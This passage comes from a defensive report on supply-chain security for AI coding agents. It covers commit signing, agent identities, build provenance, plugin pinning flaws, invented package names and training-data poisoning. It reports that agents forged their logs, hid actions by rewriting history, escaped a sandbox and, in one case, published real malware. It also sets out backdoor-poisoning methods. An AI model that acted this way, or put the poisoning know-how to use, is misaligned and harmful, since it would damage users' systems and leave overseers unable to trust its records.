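That requirement would have blocked these commits, but perhaps not a better-prepared thief with the same token. According to the documentation of pkg.go.dev's *commit-headless*, a tool for making commits through GitHub, one of GitHub's interfaces signs every commit made through it, whatever type of token the caller uses. Safety's *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* describes malware that makes signed malicious commits through this interface. A signature that the platform adds automatically shows only that somebody presented a valid token, not that the token's owner did.

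GitHub's badge also leaves gaps in several of the five steps. The CyberSec Guru's *GitHub’s “Verified” Commit Isn’t Unique* notes that a commit stays Verified even if the key's owner later revokes the key, so after a theft the badge can't separate the owner's commits from the thief's. On identity, a forum post titled *GitHub commit Verification logic flaw and bypass* describes a Verified commit that the poster had signed but that named Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as its author. GitHub can label such a commit "Partially verified" only if the impersonated person has turned on an optional setting. A project that cares about these steps should keep its own list of accepted keys and check commits against it.

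Research from July 2026 showed that an attacker without the signing key can copy a signed commit and change the digest that identifies it, while the files, author and date stay the same and the signature remains valid (The Hacker News, 2026). A list of banned digests therefore won't keep a known bad commit out. An approval tied to one digest still works, because the copy has a different digest and needs its own approval.

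### An identity for each agent

If an agent signs with its user's key, the signature passes every cryptographic check but identifies the user instead of the agent. This can happen without any intent to deceive. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote all the code for a computer-checked mathematical proof. Only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) carry any sign of an agent. The other 1,990 are in people's names, largely because the early agents ran on the researchers' own machines and inherited their Git credentials, and the team set up separate agent accounts only later.

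A separate account lets the platform refuse an agent's approvals, and lets the owner revoke the agent's access without locking out the person it works for. Guessing later which commits came from agents is a poor substitute for recording it. *AgenTag* (2026) tries to recognise agents from patterns in their pull requests, and finds that the code itself adds almost nothing to the evidence. If most of the evidence is in descriptions and formatting, anyone who wants to hide an agent's involvement can probably do so by rewriting them.

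The record still has to name a responsible person. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats whoever directs the agent as the author, regardless of how much the agent wrote. The paper's project follows a quality standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify the work, so the person who directed the agent can't be the independent reviewer. GitHub instead lists its Copilot agent as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. Either convention works if the review rule counts whoever directed the agent as involved in the change. Otherwise, that person could assign a change to an agent and then approve it as the independent reviewer.

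### What the record should hold

Someone investigating a bad change months later will want to know more than the agent's name. A useful record would contain:

- the agent, the harness and the exact version of the model
- the person or automated job that started the work, and the task
- the tools the agent used, including outside services
- the version of the code the agent started from, the version that reviewers approved, and who they were
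- digests of the full session logs, so that nobody can alter the logs unnoticed

The most common record today holds much less. Many agents add a "Co-authored-by" line to the end of the commit message. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) finds that others appear as the author or add a phrase such as "Generated by: Claude", and some leave no mark. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched for the names of three agents in these fields and found 48,563 commits in 1,219 repositories. A manual check of 500 of these commits found no misclassifications, but the search could not count agent commits without a mark.

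The line is also easy to forge. According to *IronWorm Commits as 'claude.' It Steals Your Anthropic and OpenAI Keys*, the IronWorm malware of June 2026 named "claude" as the author of all its malicious commits and backdated some of them by 13 years. In a project where agents commit every day, that name attracts little attention.

A university course described in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) used a more informative convention. Students added a line that named the agent or said "Agent: none". The researchers could then classify work without the line as undeclared, instead of assuming that a person had written it.

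GitHub has gone further with Copilot's cloud agent. Since March 2026, each of the agent's commits has linked to its session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The agent has also signed every commit since April (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). Before that, projects that required signed commits couldn't use it. The signature covers the link but not the log itself, so it can't reveal later changes to the log as a signed digest would.

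In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) of the software company JFrog propose a signed record that does include digests. In their design, a program attached to the harness logs the prompts, replies and tool calls of each session. Once the commit exists, the program signs a statement containing digests of the commit and every log. Before a merge or release, a separate check fetches the statement and the logs, verifies them and compares their contents with the project's rules.

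The worked example is a commit that limits how often customers can call an ordering service. Three sessions in the editor Cursor contributed to it. The record lists the task, the tools, the accountable programmer and the reviewer. It also records the model that the harness requested separately from the model that answered, which is useful if a provider silently switches versions.

| Record | What it can establish | Status |
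|---|---|---|
| Co-author line | Somebody typed an agent's name | Widely used |
| Copilot's signed commits | GitHub's agent made the commit, for a named user, with a link to the log | In use since April 2026 |
| Agentic Process Evidence | Which logged sessions led to which commit, with digests of the logs | Published specification; the paper reports no working system |
| Agent Trace | Who or what wrote each line | Draft, January 2026 |
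| TRACE | Which model ran under which policy, but not which commit resulted | Draft |

The JFrog format requires the harness's name and version, the owner, the result and the times. The model, the tools and the reviewers are optional, so a team that needs them must make them compulsory. The team also has to decide what happens when the record is missing. Kainan and Hershman recommend blocking the change, and they warn that GitHub counts a required check as passed if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". A badly configured check could let through changes that have no record.

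Sessions can also produce commits that never reach the main branch, because programmers often combine or rewrite commits before merging. Kainan and Hershman therefore tie the record to the commit that reaches that branch. If reviewers approved a different commit, the record should name both so that people can compare them.

A log with a valid signature can still be incomplete or false. An agent that runs outside the logging program won't appear in the log. An agent that can write to its own log can also falsify it, and METR's investigators found falsified tool calls in some of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face attack. Kainan and Hershman therefore keep the log and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools. Summaries can't replace full logs. In *Bridging the Gap*, AI-written summaries left out or obscured some of the agent's decisions.

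### Protecting the history

Each commit contains the digest of the one before it, so changing an old commit changes the digests of all the later ones. Anyone who kept an earlier copy can detect the change. But someone with enough access can replace a branch with a rewritten version, and a person who downloads the project afterwards will see a history that looks consistent and complete.

Rewriting a branch's history has good uses. Florescu did it to remove the malicious commits, so that nobody could download the malware from his branches by accident, after saving a complete copy as evidence. But a misbehaving agent can also rewrite history to hide what it did, as the agent in AISI's test did.

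Branch protection, a setting on the hosting platform, can block such rewrites on chosen branches and require reviews, signatures and successful tests before a merge. Maintainers usually protect the main branch and forget the others. The maintainers of metersphere/helm-chart, one of the projects hit by Miasma, cleaned its main branch on 8 June, but SafeDep found the malware on three other branches three days later. Of 123 infected projects that SafeDep listed publicly on 5 June, 86 were still infected on 11 June. Florescu advises searching every branch for the malware's file, because the author names on the commits don't prove who made them.

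An administrator, or anyone who takes over the administrator's account, can usually switch off branch protection. A log outside the project's control makes later rewriting of the commit history detectable. For example, the project could record the digest of its latest commit every hour in Sigstore's transparency log. If someone in June 2026 added a commit backdated to November 2023, as Miasma did, the log entries made between those dates would show that the commit was not in the history then.

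Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, explains that such a log can prove that a version existed at a certain time, in what order versions appeared, and which key was used to record them. It can't prove that the contents are true, since somebody could invent a whole session and then record it. Santos put his own log on a public blockchain at a modelled cost of less than half a cent per entry, but he tested it alone, with 14 entries on a test network. He recommends using Sigstore's log or a similar free service for timestamps instead of his own design.

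Florescu used GitHub's logs as an outside record. But an automatic system had suspended his account on 4 June, and he got it back four days later, after his case became public. A project that kept its own outside log would not have to wait for the platform's help.

### The case for signing

Signing takes effort, but Kalu and Davis argue that a well-run platform's login checks and records aren't enough without it, because those checks don't travel with the software. They count the parties that have to be trustworthy. If a producer hands a file directly to a user and the two know each other, there are two parties, and signing is optional. A central registry adds a third party, and a mirror or company cache adds a fourth. At that point, the signature is the main protection against someone swapping the file on the way.

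Kalu and Davis concede that signing can be redundant for a direct download from a secure registry. But registries aren't always secure. Attackers broke into RubyGems.org, the main registry for Ruby packages, in 2013, and in 2016 a flaw there could have let someone replace certain packages.

That argument is about finished packages, but it also applies to source code. Since the attack, Florescu has kept copies of his projects on two other hosting sites. Anyone who downloads a copy from there has no access to GitHub's records of who logged in, but the signature on a signed commit is copied with it. In another example, agents replaced a trusted container image in the cache of OpenAI's package server. A job that checked the publisher's signature would have rejected the altered image, provided the agents couldn't get the publisher's key.

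Kalu and Davis also expect signatures to help agents choose dependencies, because an agent can check a signature automatically before installing anything. Their example is solana-py, a fake package from 2022 that imitated a legitimate library and stole users' cryptocurrency keys. A signature helps here only if the agent knows which publisher to expect, since the makers of a fake package can sign it with their own key.

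Their position paper doesn't measure how many attacks signing has prevented. One good objection to relying on signatures is that a signature can cover malicious code, as it did at TanStack, so signing can't replace review. But a signature tied to a reviewed version stops someone from substituting different code after the review.

A harder problem is that an agent may be able to use its user's key without stealing it. Giving the agent its own identity doesn't help if it can still have Git sign with that key. Attackers can also steal keys, and the damage then depends on where the owner stored them and how quickly she can revoke them.

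### Where the keys must be kept

| Type of key | What a thief can do | What an agent on the same machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in a file | Copy it and sign from anywhere until the owner revokes it | Sign in the owner's name, or copy the key |
| Key held in hardware | Request signatures while connected to the device, but not copy the key | Request signatures, unless each one needs a person's touch |
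| Short-lived certificate tied to a login (Sigstore) | Little with an old key; a stolen login brings new certificates | Obtain a certificate in the owner's name if it can use her login |

A hardware key that requires a touch works well for human approvals, because an agent can't touch it. But the touch doesn't prove that the person read the code, and someone who approves nearly every prompt may touch the key just as readily. Short-lived certificates suit agents better, because nobody has to be present and the certificate can name the job. The certificate will usually have expired before anyone checks the commit, so the verifier relies on the transparency log to show that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

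Short-lived credentials are only as safe as the key used to sign them, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The agents found a signing key among the secrets stored in a cluster, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face used the key to sign identity tokens, which its services accept as proof of who is calling. With the key, the agents could make valid tokens instead of stealing them.

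The signature checks worked as designed and accepted the forged tokens because their signatures were genuine. The security vendor SecureLayer7 had first attributed the forgeries to a weakness in those checks. A stolen token represents one identity and soon expires, but an intruder with the signing key can replace each expired token with a new one, so short lifetimes offer no protection until the owner changes the key.

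The same cluster held other secrets. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) describes one stored object that contained 136 keys, and the agents also obtained a GitHub token that allowed changes to code and pull requests. With access to these secrets, the agents could impersonate users and alter software.

The stolen key signed logins, but a similar theft could also compromise signed code. An intruder who can forge tokens from a login service that Sigstore trusts can obtain certificates in the name of any user of that service. Code signatures made with those certificates will pass every cryptographic check.

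A signing key should therefore never be among the secrets of a cluster that runs unreviewed code. It belongs in a hardware device or a separate signing service that returns signatures but never releases the key. Santos also recommends this, as well as replacing keys regularly, and suggests requiring several keyholders to act together for the most powerful permissions.

The signing service must also check who is making each request, because an intruder who can't copy the key may still request signatures. It should get the calling job's identity from the platform, not from the agent, and sign only as the agent running that job. A person's approval key should stay off machines where agents run, or at least require a physical touch for each signature.

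Owners also need a way to recover from a theft. If the service records each signature in an outside log, they can list everything signed with the key after the theft and review it again. They should revoke the credentials and whatever issues new ones. SafeDep explains that GitHub can hold many tokens under one app authorisation, and that revoking one leaves the others working. Florescu's old token still worked in June because the authorisation behind it was still in force.

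## Checking where builds and dependencies came from

Users of a program usually run a package that a build server made from the source code reviewers approved, together with dependencies that perhaps nobody on the project has read. Someone who tampers with the build, the package or a dependency can get around even a careful review without changing the project's source.

To detect this, a user needs a signed record that links the package to the approved source, and an installer that refuses the package if the record is missing or wrong.

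### From source to installation

Many of these records use in-toto, an open format for attestations. Each attestation has a subject, which lists files and their digests, and a predicate, which contains claims about those files. An envelope around both carries the signature. If an attacker copies a genuine attestation and places it beside a malicious package, the package's digest won't match the one in the subject.

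The predicate can hold a test result, a list of components or, for builds, provenance. SLSA recommends a format for build provenance but does not require it. Suppose the data-cleaning project from the earlier inventory releases a new version:

1. A maintainer merges a reviewed change. The resulting commit has a digest beginning 7c1e.
2. A release job on a hosted build server fetches that commit, downloads the dependencies it needs and makes a package file with a digest beginning 9fa4.
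3. The build platform writes a statement with 9fa4… as its subject. The predicate names the repository, commit 7c1e…, the release job and the platform. The platform then signs the statement.
4. The project uploads the package and the statement to a registry.
5. The user's installer downloads both. It computes the package's digest, compares it with the subject and verifies the signature.
6. The installer compares the repository, job and platform in the predicate with those it expects for this package. If something differs, or the statement is missing, it stops.

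Step 6, comparing the source repository with the expected one, is easy to leave out. An attacker can have the same platform build a malicious package from her own repository, and the platform will sign an accurate statement about it that passes step 5. Only the comparison in step 6 exposes the package, so the user has to know which repository to expect before downloading anything.

### What each SLSA level adds

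Version 1.2 of SLSA, the current one, grades builds from L0 to L3. SLSA's *Build* sets out these requirements:

| Level | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | The build platform automatically records who built the package, how, and from which inputs | Mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that is not in the project |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record, and the user checks that it is authentic | Changes to the package after the build |
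| L3 | The platform stops builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the project's own build steps | Tampering during the build, for example by an insider or another customer of the platform |

L1 gives no protection against attackers, who can easily forge the record. At L2, they have to attack the build itself or the signing, but SLSA warns that this may still be easy. L3 is meant to force them to exploit a flaw that is beyond most attackers' abilities.

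These levels grade only the build. If a reviewer approves a malicious change, an L3 platform will still build it and issue accurate provenance. Version 1.2 therefore has separate levels for source code, which cover the history of changes and whether a project continuously enforces its controls. Dependencies also need separate checks, because a well-isolated build can still include a malicious dependency.

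### Releases that bypass or corrupt the build

Someone uploaded the unauthorised Cline release directly with a compromised key, so Cline's release workflow could not have issued a provenance statement for it. A user who required a statement from that workflow would have rejected the package. But users probably could not have applied this rule in February 2026, because a missing statement is a warning only if the project normally supplies one. Cline's changes after the incident included publishing with provenance, which suggests that earlier releases did not reliably have it.

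The malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 had valid provenance because the attackers used a shared cache to get into the real release job and took its identity token. L3 addresses both steps by requiring the platform to keep builds from influencing one another, "even within the same project", and to keep the secrets used for signing provenance out of reach of the project's build steps. Users can't add this isolation themselves, but they can prefer packages built on platforms that provide it.

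A registry's own publishing job can have the same weakness. Open VSX supplies extensions to code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf, and it runs a daily job that publishes extensions for their developers. The Hacker News' *Critical Open VSX Registry Flaw Exposes Millions of Developers* (2025) describes a flaw that the security firm Koi found in this job. The job ran the build scripts of every listed extension and all its dependencies while holding a token that could publish or overwrite any extension in the registry. A single malicious dependency could therefore have exposed every extension. Koi reported the flaw on 4 May 2025, and the maintainers deployed the final fix on 25 June.

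If an attacker had used that token, the uploads would have come from the registry's own service account, so a user who checked only an extension's publishing account would have noticed nothing wrong.

### The altered extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, an attacker replaced Anthropic's already released Claude Code extension with malicious copies in the marketplace run by Cursor, an AI code editor. According to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), Cursor said the attacker used a stolen credential to place the copies "directly on the cache" behind the marketplace. The copies were available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

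The attacker had started with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for others. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the key gave access to records of old coding sessions, some of which contained credentials. Those credentials opened several of Cursor's internal tools. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor noticed the intrusion, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attacker already had a credential that could publish extensions.

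The altered extension ran the attacker's code as soon as the editor loaded it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the code tried to set up remote access that would survive a restart. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like keys or passwords. Cursor said the remote access would have failed on most machines because one step required administrator rights, according to Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026).

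Help Net Security reported early on that the malicious copy was on Open VSX. TecnoAndroid, which covered Cursor's later and fuller account, reports that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's original extension was compromised. If so, only the copy in Cursor's cache was malicious. Kalu and Davis consider signatures most valuable in this situation, where a cache sits between the publisher and the user.

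If Anthropic had signed the extension and the editor had checked the signature, the editor would have rejected the altered copy, unless the attacker had Anthropic's key.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that agents did not check

Coding agents can also load plugins, which add tools and instructions and usually run with all the user's permissions. A marketplace can protect users from later changes by pinning a plugin. Someone reviews one commit, and the marketplace records its digest so that agents install only that version. But Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plugins with no pinned version or digest, so a user who reinstalls one gets whatever is on the default branch at the time.

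On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR published a way around pinning in four agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned commit from Git but did not check which commit they received. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository can name a branch after the pinned digest. Git may then select that branch, which contains different code, and the agent treats the installation as successful. Gemini CLI had a different version of the flaw with the same result.

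The agents had used the digest only to identify the plugin they wanted. A digest protects the recipient only if she checks the download against it. The fix is to make that check before any of the plugin's code runs.

The user doesn't have to do anything for the attack to work. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. When the marketplace changes the pin to a newer version, the agent downloads the plugin again, so the attacker can reach people who installed a harmless version months earlier.

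AIR had working demonstrations against all four agents in May and told the vendors in June. Their responses differed:

- Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0.
- Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published its report. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform does not allow branch names that imitate commit digests.
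- Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it, and directs users to its newer product, Antigravity.

GitHub's reply covers only plugins stored on GitHub, but Copilot also supports repositories elsewhere, and Bitbucket and private Git servers allow such names. A company that uses Copilot could restrict plugins to GitHub until Microsoft fixes the agent, but this would not help users of Gemini CLI.

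AIR sells protection for agent plugins, and its evidence comes from its own demonstrations, though Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed the flaw after hearing from AIR. The attacker also needs to control a plugin that people use, which AIR's earlier research suggests is feasible. In that research, AIR published a malicious skill (a package of instructions and scripts for agents) that spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed.

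### Packages that models invent

Pins and provenance help only if the user asked for the right package. Language models sometimes recommend plausibly named packages that do not exist. An attacker who notices such a name can register it and publish malicious code under it. If an agent later invents the same name, it will install the attacker's package. Researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

The best-known measurement of how often models invent packages comes from Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2025). They had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples, and 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, credits this study with showing that the problem is systematic and that attackers can exploit it. But the study tested models that are now old, so its figure is a poor estimate for current ones.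 An agent that can search a package registry may also find that a name doesn't exist, but only if it searches before an attacker registers the name.

A valid signature does not help when an agent installs a package whose name it made up. Suppose the name is "table-scrub" and an attacker registered it last week. The attacker keeps the code in a public repository, builds it on an L3 platform and publishes accurate provenance. The digest matches, the signature is valid, and the package comes from the repository named in the provenance. Step 6 requires an expected repository, but there isn't one, because no legitimate "table-scrub" has ever existed. If the installer takes the expected repository from the package's registry page, it relies on what the attacker wrote there.

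An ordinary list of recommendations can also name software that is missing from a registry. Koi found that Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae recommended extensions that did not exist on Open VSX, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. The editors had inherited the recommendations from Microsoft, whose marketplace did have those extensions. An attacker could have claimed the unused publisher names on Open VSX.

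In another case, a model published the missing package itself. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a security test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5, working in a fictional environment, found setup instructions that mentioned a nonexistent Python package. The model wrote a credential-stealing package with that name, then opened an account on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and published the package there. It had noted that publishing real malware would be wrong, but continued because it believed it was still in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner.

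An agent can also recommend a malicious package that already exists. Trent summarises the security firm Mandiant's September 2026 report of an intrusion at a software company. An attacker took over an active session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a poisoned PyPI package. Once installed, the package stole GitHub tokens and source code, and the attacker released a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's repositories. The worm also poisoned a package the company published under its own name, which led to a second infection.

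Tencent (2026) warns that attackers who don't control the session can still study which dependencies a particular model tends to add for a given kind of task, then poison those packages or exploit known flaws in them.

### Whether agents check before they install

Shan measured how often coding assistants look at evidence of where software came from. In each of 1,920 trials, an assistant had to install a copy of one of six real research projects. Some copies had no added evidence. Others came with a signed release, a build attestation, a list of components, a statement of the project's official channels, or all four. In some copies, the signature or attestation came from the wrong issuer. Shan registered the hypothesis and the counting rules before the first trial, and scored the assistants' actions from the container's logs, not from their own accounts.

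The main study used three models. A smaller supplement tested three more, but only on copies with no added evidence and copies with all four types.

| Model | Trials | Opened the evidence before deciding | Ran a verification command |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | 0 |
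| GPT-5.6 Sol (supplement) | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | 0 |

No assistant ran the check that distinguishes a genuine signature from one by the wrong issuer, so none could have told them apart. Adding evidence to the project copies had no measurable effect. The assistants opened the evidence in 8 of the 1,344 trials that included it, and the ninth case involved a project copy with contradictory descriptions of itself.

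Half of the trials used a harness that asked for approval before each command. Assistants opened the evidence in three of those 960 trials, compared with six of the 960 that had no approval step. A script approved every request, so the comparison doesn't show what a careful person would have achieved by refusing.

The trials probably understate how often assistants would check in some other situations. The assistants were installing a local copy supplied by the user, which is less suspicious than an unfamiliar package from a registry. The containers also had no internet access. A small model that runs on a laptop accounted for 1,200 of the trials, and the 50 trials of Fable 5 are compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. Shan did not test whether assistants can verify what they install when told to.

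A study by Bagmar and Saraf, which Shan cites, did use mainstream packages from registries. It tested seven models in four harnesses against 12 attacks, and no combination detected that a package version was vulnerable. Shan concludes that the program around the model has to do the verification. This seems right even if future models check more often, because a fixed rule in an installer takes few resources to run and applies whether or not the model checks.

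### A dependency policy that blocks installation

A project can enforce such rules by making its own package server the only place from which agents and build servers can install software. The policy needs four rules:

1. **Approved sources.** The server supplies only packages on a list, which gives each package's exact name, its registry and its expected repository. An agent may request an addition, but a person has to confirm that the package exists for a legitimate purpose and is the one the project needs.
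2. **Exact digests.** A lock file records the version and digest of every dependency, including the dependencies of dependencies. The installer computes the digest of each file it receives and stops if the two differ.
3. **A waiting period.** The server holds back new versions until they have been public for, say, seven days.
4. **Verification that blocks.** If an approved package normally comes with provenance, a missing or unexpected statement stops the installation. A warning is not enough, because an agent may simply continue.

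The cases above show why a project needs more than one of these rules:

| Case | Approved sources | Exact digests | Seven-day wait | Required provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised Cline release | No | Yes, for projects that stayed on an earlier version | Yes | Yes, if earlier releases had it |
| TanStack packages | No | Yes, for projects that stayed on an earlier version | Probably | No |
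| Altered extension at Cursor | No | Yes, for users with a digest of the original | Yes, if the copy had a new version number | Yes, if Anthropic supplied it and the editor checked it |
| Plugin4Shell | No | Yes, if the agent checks what it received | No | Yes, if the agent checks what it received |
| Invented package name | Yes | No | Only if someone reports it in time | No |

A digest in a lock file protects a project until somebody updates the dependency. The update records the digest of whatever the registry supplied, which may be malicious. The waiting period helps with updates. The Cline release was current for about eight hours, the Cursor extension was available for about 11, and Mythos 5's package was available for about one, so even a one-day wait would have avoided all three.

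Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem first, and malware that stays inactive for a month will outlast a seven-day wait. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a named person should be able to waive the wait for an urgent fix after reading what changed.

Few projects can require provenance from every dependency. In an earlier check of 30 research projects, Shan found signed releases in two and an attestation in one. A team can instead record which of its approved packages normally have provenance and block any new release of those packages that lacks it. This would stop a release that a thief uploads directly with a stolen key, but still allow the many projects that have never published an attestation.

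Tencent offers a plugin that checks an agent's dependency choices before a command runs. With such a check, the agent can learn early why a package is unsuitable. But a filter on commands can miss some of the many ways to install software. The package server can enforce the policy on every download if the sandbox has no other route to the internet. The server then needs the same protection as the sandbox, since agents at OpenAI broke out through a server of this kind.

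The agent must not be able to get a package accepted by editing the policy. Changes to the approved list and the lock file should therefore need a named owner's approval, and the server should read both files from the protected main branch, not from the agent's working copy.

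## Tracing and signing training data

A project can list the few hundred packages it depends on and have a person confirm each one, but nobody can do that for the documents a language model learns from, which can number in the billions and come mostly from strangers' web pages. Experiments since 2025 suggest that having many good documents gives little protection against a few bad ones.

### How few documents it takes

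Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge general collection, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples and tasks to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. An attacker who gets documents into the data for either stage can try to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

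*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

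With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of bad examples also mattered more than their proportion when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, which means training it further on a small dataset. They trained it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

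Gibberish is a mild harm, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

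In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both open questions with smaller models. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works through a command line. The backdoor survived this training, and the finished agent could respond to the trigger with a command that gave the attacker control over what ran on the user's machine.

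| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text, such as a company's name in a file path | Trigger is a rare string that the attacker has to plant |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages are the share of test prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. They also did as well as unpoisoned models on ability tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

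In this experiment, 0.1% of the text was roughly half a million documents. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string. The agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and for 0.8% with 50,000. The difference is probably noise, since each figure comes from one training run. These results suggest that making an agent take a harmful action requires more poison than making a model produce gibberish, and they don't show that 250 documents are enough for a harmful action. But at the same share of poison, the attack succeeded more often as model size increased, and commercial models are far larger than any Hu and colleagues trained.

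### Getting documents into the collection

Anthropic argues that it is harder for an attacker to get documents into a developer's training data than to produce enough of them.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to poison training data and examined ten popular datasets. Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the contents separately. Someone who buys an expired domain on the list can give later users something other than what the compilers saw. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot preserves the edit even if a moderator soon reverses it. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

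Neither method is expensive. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. This guidance estimates that about $1,000 often buys enough expired domains to poison a dataset, and that $60 is sometimes enough. It also reports that frontrunning could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, which Souly and colleagues convert to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. That is more than the share Hu and colleagues used, although an attacker would need an enormous number of edits to reach it.

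Wikipedia is a small part of models' training data, and most other sites have no public snapshot schedule. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can plant text on a broader range of sites through comment sections and other public discussion features, which let outsiders add text to pages they don't own. Because developers filter the pages they collect, the researchers also built a method for estimating whether planted text survives collection and filtering.

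### What reading a sample can find

Suppose an attacker has placed 250 documents in a collection of a billion, and the developer pays people to read a random million. Each of the attacker's documents has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%.

| Documents read | Chance that the sample contains at least one bad document | Average number of bad documents in the sample |
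|---|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 22% | 0.25 |
| 10 million | 92% | 2.5 |
| 100 million | Over 99.9% | 25 |
| 600 million | Over 99.9% | 150 |

Reading ten million documents at 30 seconds each would take one person roughly 50 years of full-time work. Reviewers also have to recognise the bad documents. If they recognise half of the bad documents they see, the 22% falls to 12%. Half may be optimistic, because the most effective poison in Hu's experiment read like ordinary technical writing.

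Finding one bad document doesn't remove the threat. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, so a developer would want to remove at least 150 of the 250. A developer reading at random would have to read 600 million documents, on average, to find that many. But the first one can lead to the rest if the developer has a record of where each document came from and can look up what else came from the same site or account.

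Such a record also allows better sampling. If the billion documents come from 100,000 sites, the developer can read ten from each, which is again a million. If all 250 bad documents are on one site with 500 pages, half of that site is bad, and the ten pages read will almost certainly include a bad one. An attacker who spreads the documents over 250 sites of 10,000 pages each lowers the chance of finding one back to 22%, but has to get text onto all 250 sites.

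Automatic filters can check every document, but Hu and colleagues point out that they would have to catch nearly every bad one. The NSA guidance recommends filters, along with adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. The advice to add clean data appeared five months before the 250-document study, in which mixing extra clean data with the poison barely helped. Clean training after the poison did weaken one backdoor, so the order may matter, but volume alone is not a reliable defense.

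### Data written by other models

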